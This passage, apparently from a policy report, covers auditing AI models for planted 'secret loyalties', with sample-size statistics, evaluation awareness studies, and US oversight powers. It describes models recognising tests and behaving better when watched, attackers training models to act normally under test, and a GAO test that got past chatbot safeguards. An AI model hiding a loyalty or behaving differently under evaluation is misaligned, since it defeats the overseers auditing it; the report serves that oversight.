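Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. Suppose one ordinary prompt in 10,000 meets the activation condition, and the behaviour then appears 70% of the time. Then *p* is 0.00007, and the auditors need about 42,800 prompts.

Better scenarios reduce that number enormously:

| How the auditors choose prompts | Share that meet the condition | Chance per prompt | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
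|---|---|---|---|
| At random from ordinary work | 1 in 10,000 | 0.007% | About 42,800 |
| Scenarios written around the right principal | 1 in 20 (assumed) | 3.5% | 85 |
| Scenarios written around the principal and the condition | All | 70% | 3 |

A month spent with analysts and counter-intelligence officers may therefore help more than a larger computing budget. But the auditors don't know which row applies to them. If none of their scenarios meets the condition, *p* is zero and no number of prompts will help.

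The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of loyal behaviour after a clean result. If 30 prompts produce no loyal behaviour, the limit is the rate *p* that would still give that result 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 9.5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean prompts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

These limits hold only if every answer is a separate try, which is often untrue. Lamerton and Roger's 30 answers per technique came from ten prompts, each run three times. If a model always reacted the same way to a given prompt, they would have had only ten tries, and the true rate could be as high as 26%.

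For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) treats all paraphrases of a question as a single unit. It also cites research which found that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. For the memo assistant, rewording one sanctions file fifty times is therefore a poor substitute for testing fifty different files.

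To detect softened warnings, the auditors have to compare rates, because any single memo might be soft by accident. Suppose the assistant leaves out 5% of warnings about most suppliers but 15% of warnings about one. The auditors need about 140 memos per supplier for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if they accept the usual one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm. If the favoured supplier's rate is only 8%, they need about 1,050. Running the same files under both suppliers' names can reduce these numbers, because the files are then equally difficult for both.

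Kaplan suggests two checks on the method. The first is to run the same memos twice under the same supplier's name. Any difference between the runs is noise, so the auditors should distrust a gap between suppliers that is no bigger than that difference. The second is to try the method on models with a known amount of the problem. If the developer allows fine-tuning, the auditors can plant loyalties of different strengths in copies of the memo assistant and find the weakest loyalty their scenarios can detect.

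Kaplan trained two small models on varying amounts of harmful medical advice, so his experiments concern general misbehaviour and not loyalty, but one result should still worry auditors. When one of the models reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal until 90% of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful examples rose. The auditors should therefore run their memos with reasoning both on and off, particularly if the agency might turn reasoning down to save money.

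Kaplan also found that an average over many kinds of question could hide a change that was clear in one or two. The auditors should therefore score each kind of memo separately. But with 12 principals and ten kinds of memo, they will be making 120 comparisons, and a model with no hidden loyalty will cross the one-in-twenty threshold in about six of them by chance.

The auditors can reduce false alarms by rerunning only the suspicious comparisons with new files. About 0.3 false alarms remain for each honest model after a second round, and about 0.015 after a third. However, a real slant that has an 80% chance of showing up in each round shows up in all three only about half the time. The auditors can improve those odds by running more memos in the later rounds, when they have fewer comparisons to make.

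### When the model recognises the test

All of these calculations assume that the assistant behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which was which. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best.

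Those figures probably overstate how often a model notices without being asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, although that assumes the models answered honestly. An auditor might search the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion. That gives only a lower limit, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), because a model can notice a test without writing that down. In AISI's simulated attack scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

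A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, but it doesn't always. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, compared with 39% of the other runs, and two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they showed suspicion. But in one run a model suspected a test, considered that it should perhaps refuse, and carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. Kaplan cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested, and he saw no sign that test recognition had affected his own results.

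Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested provide better evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes one in which Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that models which learn about evaluations during training may behave more safely in them without ever mentioning that they are being tested.

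A secret loyalty makes this problem worse, because an attacker can train the model to behave normally whenever a prompt looks like a test. If the model detects 90% of the auditors' scenarios and behaves normally in all of those, the auditors need ten times as many prompts, or about 850 instead of the 85 in the table. If it detects all of them, the audit will find nothing however long it runs.

An honest audit sometimes ends without a verdict. The forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, could not produce meaningful results for an Anthropic model because the model recognised the tests too often. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the July incident because it so often concluded that its surroundings were simulated.

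The auditors of the memo assistant can make their tests harder for the model to recognize. They can build scenarios from saved prompts and run them through the software that staff actually use. Before the main tests, they can mix their scenarios with real work, ask other companies' models to pick out the tests, and rewrite the ones that are easiest to spot. Li and colleagues designed their method to work with any model an auditor can query, without special access. They recommend publishing a score for test recognition beside the main results.

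Auditors should also treat good and bad behaviour differently. They learn little from a fair memo if the assistant suspected a test, but they should take a slanted one seriously even if the assistant described the supplier as fictional in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues make the same recommendation after studying Mythos 5's attack.

### Examining the model and its training data

If the developer grants more access, the auditors can check whether a slant in the memos has a visible cause inside the model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that they should look at whether the model gives one person or company an influence over its decisions that comparable ones don't have. Any model will have internal activity about a well-known supplier, so finding it isn't evidence of a loyalty. If suppressing that activity changes the memo, the auditors should repeat the experiment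 for the comparison suppliers.

2vane's *LoyalLens*, an early open-source tool, tries to make this distinction by separating the reasons for a model's actions from its mere preferences. Such methods may work less well on a narrow loyalty that links one trigger directly to one response, because that kind of loyalty may leave fewer traces. A backdoor scanner is a better choice for that case.

With access to the training data, the auditors can search for the names on their list and compare how the examples treat them. They can do this by grading all the training memos about each supplier as a group, with the names hidden, just as they grade the assistant's own output. Reading examples one at a time is not enough, because an attacker can split the work between pre-training and post-training so that neither part looks suspicious alone, and researchers have passed traits from one model to another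 through data that seemed harmless.

This kind of access is most useful after the matched runs have revealed suspicious behavior. An auditor who already knows that warnings about supplier A disappear can search the weights for the cause, rather than looking through trillions of numbers with no particular suspicion.

### The second team and the value of an alarm

Suppose the auditors have tried their methods on 30 copies of the assistant with planted loyalties and caught six, a detection rate of 20%. They have also tried 300 honest copies and wrongly accused three, a false-alarm rate of 1%. Assume too that one model in 1,000 on the market is secretly loyal. Nobody knows the real figure, but this one makes the arithmetic easy to follow. If the auditors examined 100,000 models, they would get these results:

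| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly loyal | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,019 | 98,981 | 100,000 |

Before the audit, the chance that a given model had a hidden loyalty was 0.100%. After a pass, it is 80 out of 98,981, or 0.081%, so three months of auditing have hardly changed the odds. An alarm raises the chance about twentyfold, but only to 20 out of 1,019. About 98% of alarms are false, so an agency that cancelled a contract because of one would almost always be punishing an honest developer.

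A better detection rate makes a pass useful. If the audit caught 90% of loyal models, a pass would lower the chance that a model is loyal to about 0.01%. Outside evidence helps to interpret an alarm. If the FBI had learned that a foreign service had recruited an engineer on the post-training team, officials might reasonably start from a one-in-ten chance that the model is loyal. An alarm from the same imperfect audit would then be right about 69% of the time.

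A second team can also sort real alarms from false ones. If its mistakes were independent of the first team's, only about 14 of the 1,019 suspected models would fail both audits, and four of those would have hidden loyalties. The chance that a suspected model had a hidden loyalty would rise from 2% after one failed audit to 29% after two.

However, two teams that share scenarios, a grader and training will tend to make the same mistakes. The double negatives that misled AISI's auditors in its contest would probably have misled another team with the same probes. The second team should write its own scenarios from the same list of principals, use a grader from another developer, and not see the first team's results until it has recorded its own. The agency can also check whether the teams are still paying attention in the third month by mixing a few doctored copies of the assistant with the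 real ones, without telling either team which are which.

### Wording the finding

When Souly and colleagues reported "no confirmed instances of research sabotage", they limited the claim to one kind of behaviour and didn't say that the models were safe. A loyalty certificate should be equally narrow, and should also state how large a slant the auditors could have missed. For the memo assistant, with invented numbers, it might read:

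> Two teams spent three months testing the version of the assistant identified by the attached hash, with the instructions and document search that staff now use. They could examine the weights but not the training data. They looked for favouritism towards 12 people and organisations in ten kinds of memo, in English, with the model's reasoning on and off. Neither team found favouritism that the other could reproduce. They had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in omitted warnings from 5% to 15%, and could easily have missed a smaller one. The same methods detected 6 of 30 practice models with planted loyalties and wrongly flagged 3 of 300 without them. When asked, the model identified 40% of the scenarios as tests. The teams did not search for passwords or test for favouritism towards anyone else. This finding no longer applies if the model, its instructions or its document search changes.

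An official would find this less reassuring than "passed", but could use it to make decisions. An official who reads that the audit missed 24 of 30 planted loyalties might keep the assistant away from contract awards, or pay for a second model to check its summaries. The public version should probably leave out the 12 names and the scenarios, since an attacker could use them to choose a principal nobody had tested or to train a model to pass. Cleared officials at the agency would need the full list, because a certificate that covers 12 foreign ministers doesn't help someone who is worried about a supplier.

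If the auditors find a slant, they should describe the behaviour before they suggest a cause. For example, they could report that "the assistant left out warnings about supplier A three times as often as warnings about four similar suppliers", which another team can check. The memos alone cannot show that the developer built in a loyalty to supplier A, because the model could have picked up the preference from its training text. The finding about warnings is enough for the agency to stop using the assistant for contracts while investigators search the developer's logs for evidence that the preference was built in.

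## The Government Accountability Office and inspectors general as auditors

Investigators need a legal right to search a developer's logs. For decades, two kinds of American watchdog have had wide powers to demand records. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Inspectors general work inside the agencies they audit and report to both the agency's head and Congress.

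| | GAO | Inspectors general |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the head | Congress, by impeachment or a joint resolution | Usually the president, who must first give Congress reasons |
| Access to an agency's records | Most records, with a right to sue for them | Everything available to the agency |
| Access to a developer's records | Those directly connected with a government contract | Any relevant documents or data, by subpoena |
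| Main limit on intelligence work | GAO can't sue, and agencies may withhold records of core activities | The agency's head can stop an audit, but must tell Congress |

### What happens when an agency refuses

If an agency refuses to give GAO a record, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, writes to the agency's head and waits 20 days for an answer. If the agency still withholds the record, the comptroller general formally reports the refusal to the president, the White House budget director, the attorney general and Congress. After another 20 days, GAO can ask a federal court to order the agency to hand over the record.

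The White House can prevent the lawsuit if the president or the budget director certifies that a record reveals internal deliberations and that releasing it would seriously impair the government's work. A memo that sets out options for a senior official clearly reveals internal deliberations, so the documents that would show whether the memo assistant had slanted its advice may be among the easiest to withhold.

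GAO rarely sues. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for the records of his energy task force, and a judge dismissed the case because the comptroller general had suffered no personal injury. GAO did not appeal. Congress reaffirmed GAO's right to sue in 2017, but agencies still refuse requests. GAO asked six agencies what access the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had to their systems. Two of the six disputed GAO's authority to investigate, and GAO could not establish whether DOGE had followed security rules (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). The administration argues that GAO has no authority over the executive branch at all (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*).

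Inspectors general have stronger access rights inside their own agencies, because the law entitles them to all materials available to the agency. They can also subpoena documents and data from companies and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The Defense Department's inspector general can subpoena witnesses too, so auditors could question a particular engineer even if the company preferred to send someone else.

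Intelligence work is harder for both GAO and inspectors general to examine. GAO can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence tells agencies to cooperate with GAO in general, but to withhold information on core work such as intelligence analysis. A CIA version of the memo assistant would probably fall under that exception. Congress has also shown little interest in such reviews. In 2008, the comptroller general told senators that GAO still had office space at the NSA but didn't use it because nobody was asking for audits there.

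The CIA and the NSA have their own inspectors general, whose staff hold the necessary clearances. But the defense secretary can stop the Defense Department's inspector general from auditing intelligence matters, and the CIA director can stop an audit to protect vital national security interests. Each must then explain the decision to Congress.

### Whether these powers reach a developer's weights

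GAO has only a narrow right to examine contractors' records. Larger federal contracts normally let it examine records that are "directly pertinent" to the contract, and in 1983 the Supreme Court interpreted similar wording narrowly. GAO had sought cost records from Merck, a drug company that had sold medicines to the government at fixed prices. The court allowed GAO to see records of manufacturing costs but not of general spending on research and marketing, unless Merck had charged that spending to the contracts.

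An AI developer could make the same argument about the training data for a model it sells to everybody. GAO would have a better claim to the examples a contractor wrote to fine-tune a model for the government, since the contractor produced them under its contract.

Some AI agreements give auditors even less access. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an "other transaction", an arrangement for prototypes that avoids many procurement rules. GAO normally gets access to records under such agreements when they exceed $5 million, but the Pentagon can waive this requirement.

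An inspector general's subpoena is a more promising tool. By law it can cover data "in any medium" and physical objects, which seems broad enough to include weights and training examples. A developer could still object in court that the demand was irrelevant or too burdensome, and it is unclear how a judge would rule on a model worth billions of dollars. An inspector general also gets whatever access the agency has. If the weights are stored on an Energy Department supercomputer, that department's inspector general can argue that they are available to the agency. Under contract terms like those in GSA's March draft, an agency's inspector general could also see any record the agency could demand from an integrator.

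Contractors now have a reason to answer auditors more slowly. On 20 November 2026, President Trump ordered them to consult the administration about inquiries from Congress and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). Those who disobey could lose their contracts. It is unclear whether a GAO request counts as an inquiry from Congress, but a developer with large federal contracts may treat it as one to avoid the risk of losing them.

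### Audits of inventories, policies and controls

In 2021, GAO published a framework for auditing AI. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and gives auditors questions and procedures for each. Some of these would help an audit for hidden loyalties, particularly those on where a system's data came from.

In a 2024 report, GAO applied 11 of the framework's practices to a Department of Homeland Security tool that looks for personal information in cybersecurity data. The department had fully adopted four. It had not documented the sources of the data used to develop the tool, or assessed whether that data was reliable. GAO also found that one of the two cybersecurity systems on the department's AI inventory wasn't AI. An auditor looking for a planted loyalty would want to know that the data sources were undocumented, but GAO could discover that without running the tool.

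The later reports mostly count and describe AI uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the number of AI uses reported by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while their uses of generative AI increased ninefold. An October 2026 GAO report on the Defense Department, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, counts 378 reported uses there. These counts are a poor measure of scale, because one entry could cover a portal with more than a million users. An auditor can learn from an inventory that an agency drafts memos with a model, but not whose interests those memos favour.

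GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 purchases at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Some officials told GAO they had trouble finding technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. The agencies also didn't regularly collect lessons from one purchase and apply them to the next, so an office that discovered a slanted assistant might never warn the others.

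The October report recommends that the Defense Department address its shortage of staff for responsible AI, the department's term for making AI safe and trustworthy. The office in charge of that work had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

Inspectors general have done similar work. In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general found that military offices and contractors did not consistently protect the data behind their AI projects. An intruder who altered that data might plant a hidden loyalty in a model, but the audit examined security controls, not the models themselves. In 2022 the same office reviewed how officials managed the contracts for Project Maven, the military AI programme that grew into today's Maven system. The inspectors general of the Defense Department and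 the NSA also opened a joint evaluation of how the NSA was bringing AI into signals intelligence.

### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

GAO has tested AI models' behavior at least once. In spring 2026, its staff used ordinary accounts to see whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan an attack, and they got past the safeguards of all four. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers didn't know about the tests, which differed somewhat from GAO's usual reviews of government.

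Secrecy would be just as useful in a loyalty audit, because a developer that doesn't know who is testing its model can't send the auditor's prompts to a copy without the hidden loyalty. GAO's investigators have long experience of posing as members of the public. In 2014, for example, they obtained subsidised health insurance by phone or online for 11 of 12 fictitious applicants.

The test was designed to find misuse. Each model received one scenario, and one successful misuse was enough to show that its safeguards could fail. Anthropic objected to comparisons between the models, and FedScoop reported that all four companies said their products had since improved. To audit models for hidden loyalties, GAO would need to run matched tasks many times.

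GAO could do this for a simple case. It sent more than 300 prompts to one of the companies, and comparing two suppliers would take 280 memos. That is based on the 140 per supplier calculated earlier for detecting a rise in omitted warnings from 5% to 15%. GAO could run the comparison on commercial products now, without new legal powers. However, a consumer account would not show how the government's version behaves with its own fine-tune, instructions and document search.

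To check the government version, GAO could start by asking the agency for the assistant's prompts and answers, if the agency keeps them, and comparing the summaries with the original reports. It could also ask the agency to rerun some of the work with suppliers' names swapped, although GAO's right to records doesn't clearly include a right to have new ones made.

### GAO's technical staff and laboratory

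In 2019 GAO set up a team for science, technology assessment and analytics, which has since grown to more than 100 people, including engineers and scientists. GAO also opened an Innovation Lab, where data scientists build and test tools for its auditors. Staff from the two groups could design a fair comparison of memos and check the statistics.

They have less publicly documented experience of examining how models work internally. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), one of the team's technology assessments, takes its examples of AI-assisted attacks from industry reporting. In the chatbot test, GAO asked outside experts whether the models' plans would work. Congress usually wants GAO to gather and check other people's knowledge, but that work wouldn't prepare staff to search a model's internal activity for a supplier's influence.

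### The inspectors general removed in 2025

An inspector general's access to records is of little use to an audit if the president can dismiss the inspector general before the audit is finished. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one and, since 2022, detailed reasons specific to that person. On 24 January 2025 President Trump removed 17 inspectors general without doing either. They received identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities", according to The Independent, and the removals affected all but two cabinet departments. They included Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, who had earlier held the same job at the NSA.

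Storch and seven others sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, Judge Ana Reyes denied them emergency relief in February. At a hearing in March, she worried that reinstatement would achieve little, since the president could immediately put them on leave and then remove them again with proper notice.

In September 2025 she ruled that the president had broken the law. "That much is obvious," she wrote, as quoted by CBS News. But she did not reinstate the inspectors general. According to Government Executive (2025), she reasoned that the missing notice breached a statute but was not the kind of extraordinary situation that justifies an injunction. She put off a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled on Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

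The ruling leaves the notice requirement in force, but a president can ignore it with little consequence. An inspector general dismissed after suspecting that the memo assistant favoured someone close to the president might win a lawsuit months later, but somebody else would be in charge of the audit by then.

### Who will lead GAO

The president can't dismiss the comptroller general but nominates each one for a single 15-year term. Gene Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025. He had already designated Orice Williams Brown, who has worked at GAO for more than three decades, to act in his place, and according to GAO she has all the powers of the office until the Senate confirms a successor. GAO would also need lawyers in a dispute over access to a model, and its organisation chart (GAO, 2026) shows two senior legal posts vacant in June and two more with acting heads.

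By law, a bipartisan panel of ten members of Congress recommends candidates for GAO chief to the president. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that the panel must recommend at least three. On 16 November 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland without waiting for the panel. Ueland is deputy director for management at the White House budget office. The director of that office can block GAO's lawsuits over records. GAO has repeatedly accused the administration of illegally withholding money that Congress had approved.

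At his hearing, Ueland promised to oversee the administration he had served and said he was not there "as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, *'I'm not here as a plant.'*, 2026). A Senate committee advanced his nomination at the start of December, but Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, kept it out of a group vote (Heckman, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*, 2026). Tillis objects to the way the White House bypassed Congress and says he will keep blocking the nomination (Political Wire, *Thom Tillis Confirms He'll Keep Blocking Nominee*, 2026). The nomination will lapse if the Senate doesn't vote before this Congress ends in January, and Democrats will control the next Senate.

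The next comptroller general could shape GAO's approach to AI until the early 2040s. The comptroller general can start audits without a request from Congress, and could decide whether testing models for hidden loyalties is part of GAO's work.

### A model-testing unit that answers to Congress

The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, either within GAO or as a new body with similar protection, mainly because executive auditors have little incentive to look for loyalty to their own superiors. The June order on frontier models does not fill this gap. It gives GAO no role, as Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*.

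The evaluator would have a legal right to test both the government and commercial versions of models. It would attack the models to find out whether they put any executive official above the law and the Constitution, then report to Congress and publish what it could. Loyalty to the law is hard to test because officials and courts often disagree about what the law requires. The evaluator would do better to ask a model the same legal question about a president of each party and see whether the answer changes.

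GAO's existing right of access covers only records directly connected with a contract. Congress would need to extend it explicitly to weights, training data, logs and interviews with staff, and specify how auditors should protect this information. The new law would also need to cover models that the intelligence agencies use, or the evaluator would have to leave out some of the most sensitive memos in government.

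Money is a smaller obstacle for GAO than for the Commerce Department's testing centre. If 30 specialists each cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total would be $9 million, about 1% of GAO's budget of roughly $812 million. Computing would add to that. Some specialists would turn down the salary, but GAO sets its own pay scales outside the ordinary civil service system. It already has auditors with clearances who review secret weapons programmes. It would have to add secure computers big enough to run a frontier model, or borrow them from a national laboratory that belongs to the executive branch.

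Auditors working for Congress would face political risks too. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half, though the final law kept it about the same. In 1995 a new congressional majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, a separate agency of Congress with 143 staff and a budget of about $22 million. A unit inside GAO would probably be harder to abolish than a new body, but it would depend on GAO's leader, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

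The evaluator could not stop an agency from using a disloyal model, either. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't give the comptroller general the power to carry out laws, because Congress can remove the comptroller general from office. A GAO unit could therefore only recommend that the agency replace the memo assistant. The agency would have to tell Congress within 180 days how it had responded, and Congress could then refuse to pay for the model.

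The Foundation for American Innovation thinks developers may welcome such audits, because a company under pressure from an official to plant a loyalty could answer that the auditors would catch it. That isn't yet true, since auditors have often missed planted loyalties in experiments, but even a modest chance of exposure might deter an official from asking.

The foundation also suggests that independent researchers and non-profits begin testing commercial models now, before Congress acts. Congressional offices mostly use the same products as the public, so these tests would cover some of the models used to help write laws. If developers got used to outside audits, it would also be harder to shut the auditors out quietly later.

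## When the auditor answers to the official who might gain

The case for an evaluator under Congress depends on incentives. Testers in the executive branch have good reason to catch a model that secretly serves a company or a foreign state, because such a model harms the government they work for. They have much less reason to catch one that serves the president, a cabinet secretary or a senior aide, because that person may control their jobs, their budget or the release of their report.

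Suppose the memo assistant plays down reports that embarrass a senior White House aide. CAISI, the NSA and the defence test offices all answer to the president, so none of them could report the problem without embarrassing their own boss. The Foundation for American Innovation makes this argument about the executive branch, whichever party holds it.

The executive has power over the testers' jobs and funding, over what they publish, and over the companies whose models they test. It might use its access to models to shape them as well as check them. The events of 2026 bear on all of this, but they can show only how much an official who wanted a secret loyalty could have done, because no public evidence suggests that any official asked a developer for one.

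### Posts, money and the reporting line

The White House can choose and remove CAISSI's leaders. When it removed Collin Burns in April, observers attributed the decision partly to its hostility to Anthropic, his former employer, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the centre's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

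Part of CAISI's funding also depends on the administration. Congress gives it $10 million a year, but Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million because the centre is spending half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Executive officials run that fund, so about a third of this year's money needed their approval.

CISA, the cybersecurity agency that helps write the classified hacking benchmark, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. Those cuts went well beyond AI, so they are weak evidence that anyone wanted to control the testing of models.

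Two White House officials now help to run CAISSI: Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the commerce secretary had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. Three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to them. This fits the informal reporting line that ABC News described in November, citing sources who stayed anonymous to protect current staff from repercussions.

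A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That explanation is believable, since Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls took it offline, and that the results apparently had little influence on the decision. Even an independent testing centre is of little use if officials don't consult it.

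The arrangement still gives one office a great deal of control. Cairncross's office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models from the UK AI Security Institute in September. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the June order gives the White House chief of staff a role in the provision on covered frontier models. Under the order's text, reproduced by CNAS (2026), the chief of staff acts through the national cyber director. If CAISSI found that the memo assistant favoured someone in the White House, its report would go first to that person's colleagues.

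### The publication halt and the secret framework

In June 2026 officials told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the June order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, names Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. The officials were reportedly worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally.

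Senator Budd, a Republican, opposed the halt in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), arguing that the published assessments help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. CAISI's July assessments covered only Chinese models, and by November it had stopped publishing again.

Officials may have followed that pattern because they judged that a report on a powerful American hacking model would help attackers more than a report on a weaker Chinese one. Or they may have been willing to publish criticism only of foreign companies. Either motive would lead to the same releases, so the record doesn't show which one they had. Whether the administration published a loyalty finding would be a better test of its motives, because a report that a model favours a certain official need not contain anything useful to a hacker.

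CBS News (2026) reported that by 10 September the White House still hadn't published its August framework for testing models before release. The non-profit Protect Democracy had requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act in August, along with the list of "trusted partners" who get early access to models and the legal basis for the scheme. The group sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

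The government's first response was 132 pages long, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought it revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the government still refused to release any of the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

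Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the government's list of what it withheld, 60 pages in all:

| Withheld records | Main reasons given |
|---|---|
| The framework itself, seven pages | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberations |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners could have early access | National security, the same law, confidential customer lists |
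| A draft executive order from May | Internal deliberations and legal advice |

The customer lists are reasonable to protect, but the claim about the framework is harder to accept. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) notes that the June order called for a classified benchmark but said nothing about classifying the framework. It also quotes a White House official who suggested in August that the framework was unclassified and that the White House simply didn't want to "broadcast" it. The national security exemption covers only properly classified records, so either somebody classified the framework later or the official was wrong. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

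Because of the secrecy, an agency buying the memo assistant can't find out whether the framework tests for favouritism or who would see the result. If the agency hears nothing, it can't tell a clean result from a suppressed one.

### Leverage over developers

The companies depend on the government for more than contracts. The Foundation for American Innovation mentions export licences for chips, antitrust cases and the security approvals that decide which products agencies may buy. A developer that wants favourable decisions on these matters may try to guess, without being asked, what officials would like its models to say.

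Officials of both parties have used this kind of pressure. During the pandemic, Biden's White House pressed social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation, while officials publicly discussed changing the law that protects those companies. Two courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

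The clearest example from 2026 is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons ruled that out. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a term for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. They told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work.

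Two courts have since disagreed about the designation, which the Pentagon made under two different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's supporting record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that the judge found the designation was "unlawful retaliation".

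The federal appeals court in Washington considered the designation under the other law, which concerns government purchasing. It declined to suspend the designation in April (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)) and upheld it in September by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

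In October, Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought in late November that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

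This is good evidence that the executive can punish a developer severely for an open disagreement, and that the courts take months to respond. The June export controls worked even faster. According to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply. But the government also needs the models, which limits its leverage. The NSA, for example, used Mythos Preview despite the designation.

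The appeals court also considered a worry close to hidden behaviour, the department's fear that a developer would quietly change a model to serve the developer instead of the customer. An independent audit could have shown the judges whether there was any sign of this in the versions of Claude in use, though it couldn't have ruled out a later change. Without an audit, the court had to decide whether the fear was reasonable.

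The case suggests a second conflict of interest. A tester in the executive branch may overlook a model's loyalty to the tester's own chief, but it may also be too quick to find a hidden loyalty in a model from a company its chief dislikes. False alarms are common even among honest auditors, so a hostile official would often have some suspicious result to cite.

### Who decides what counts as neutral

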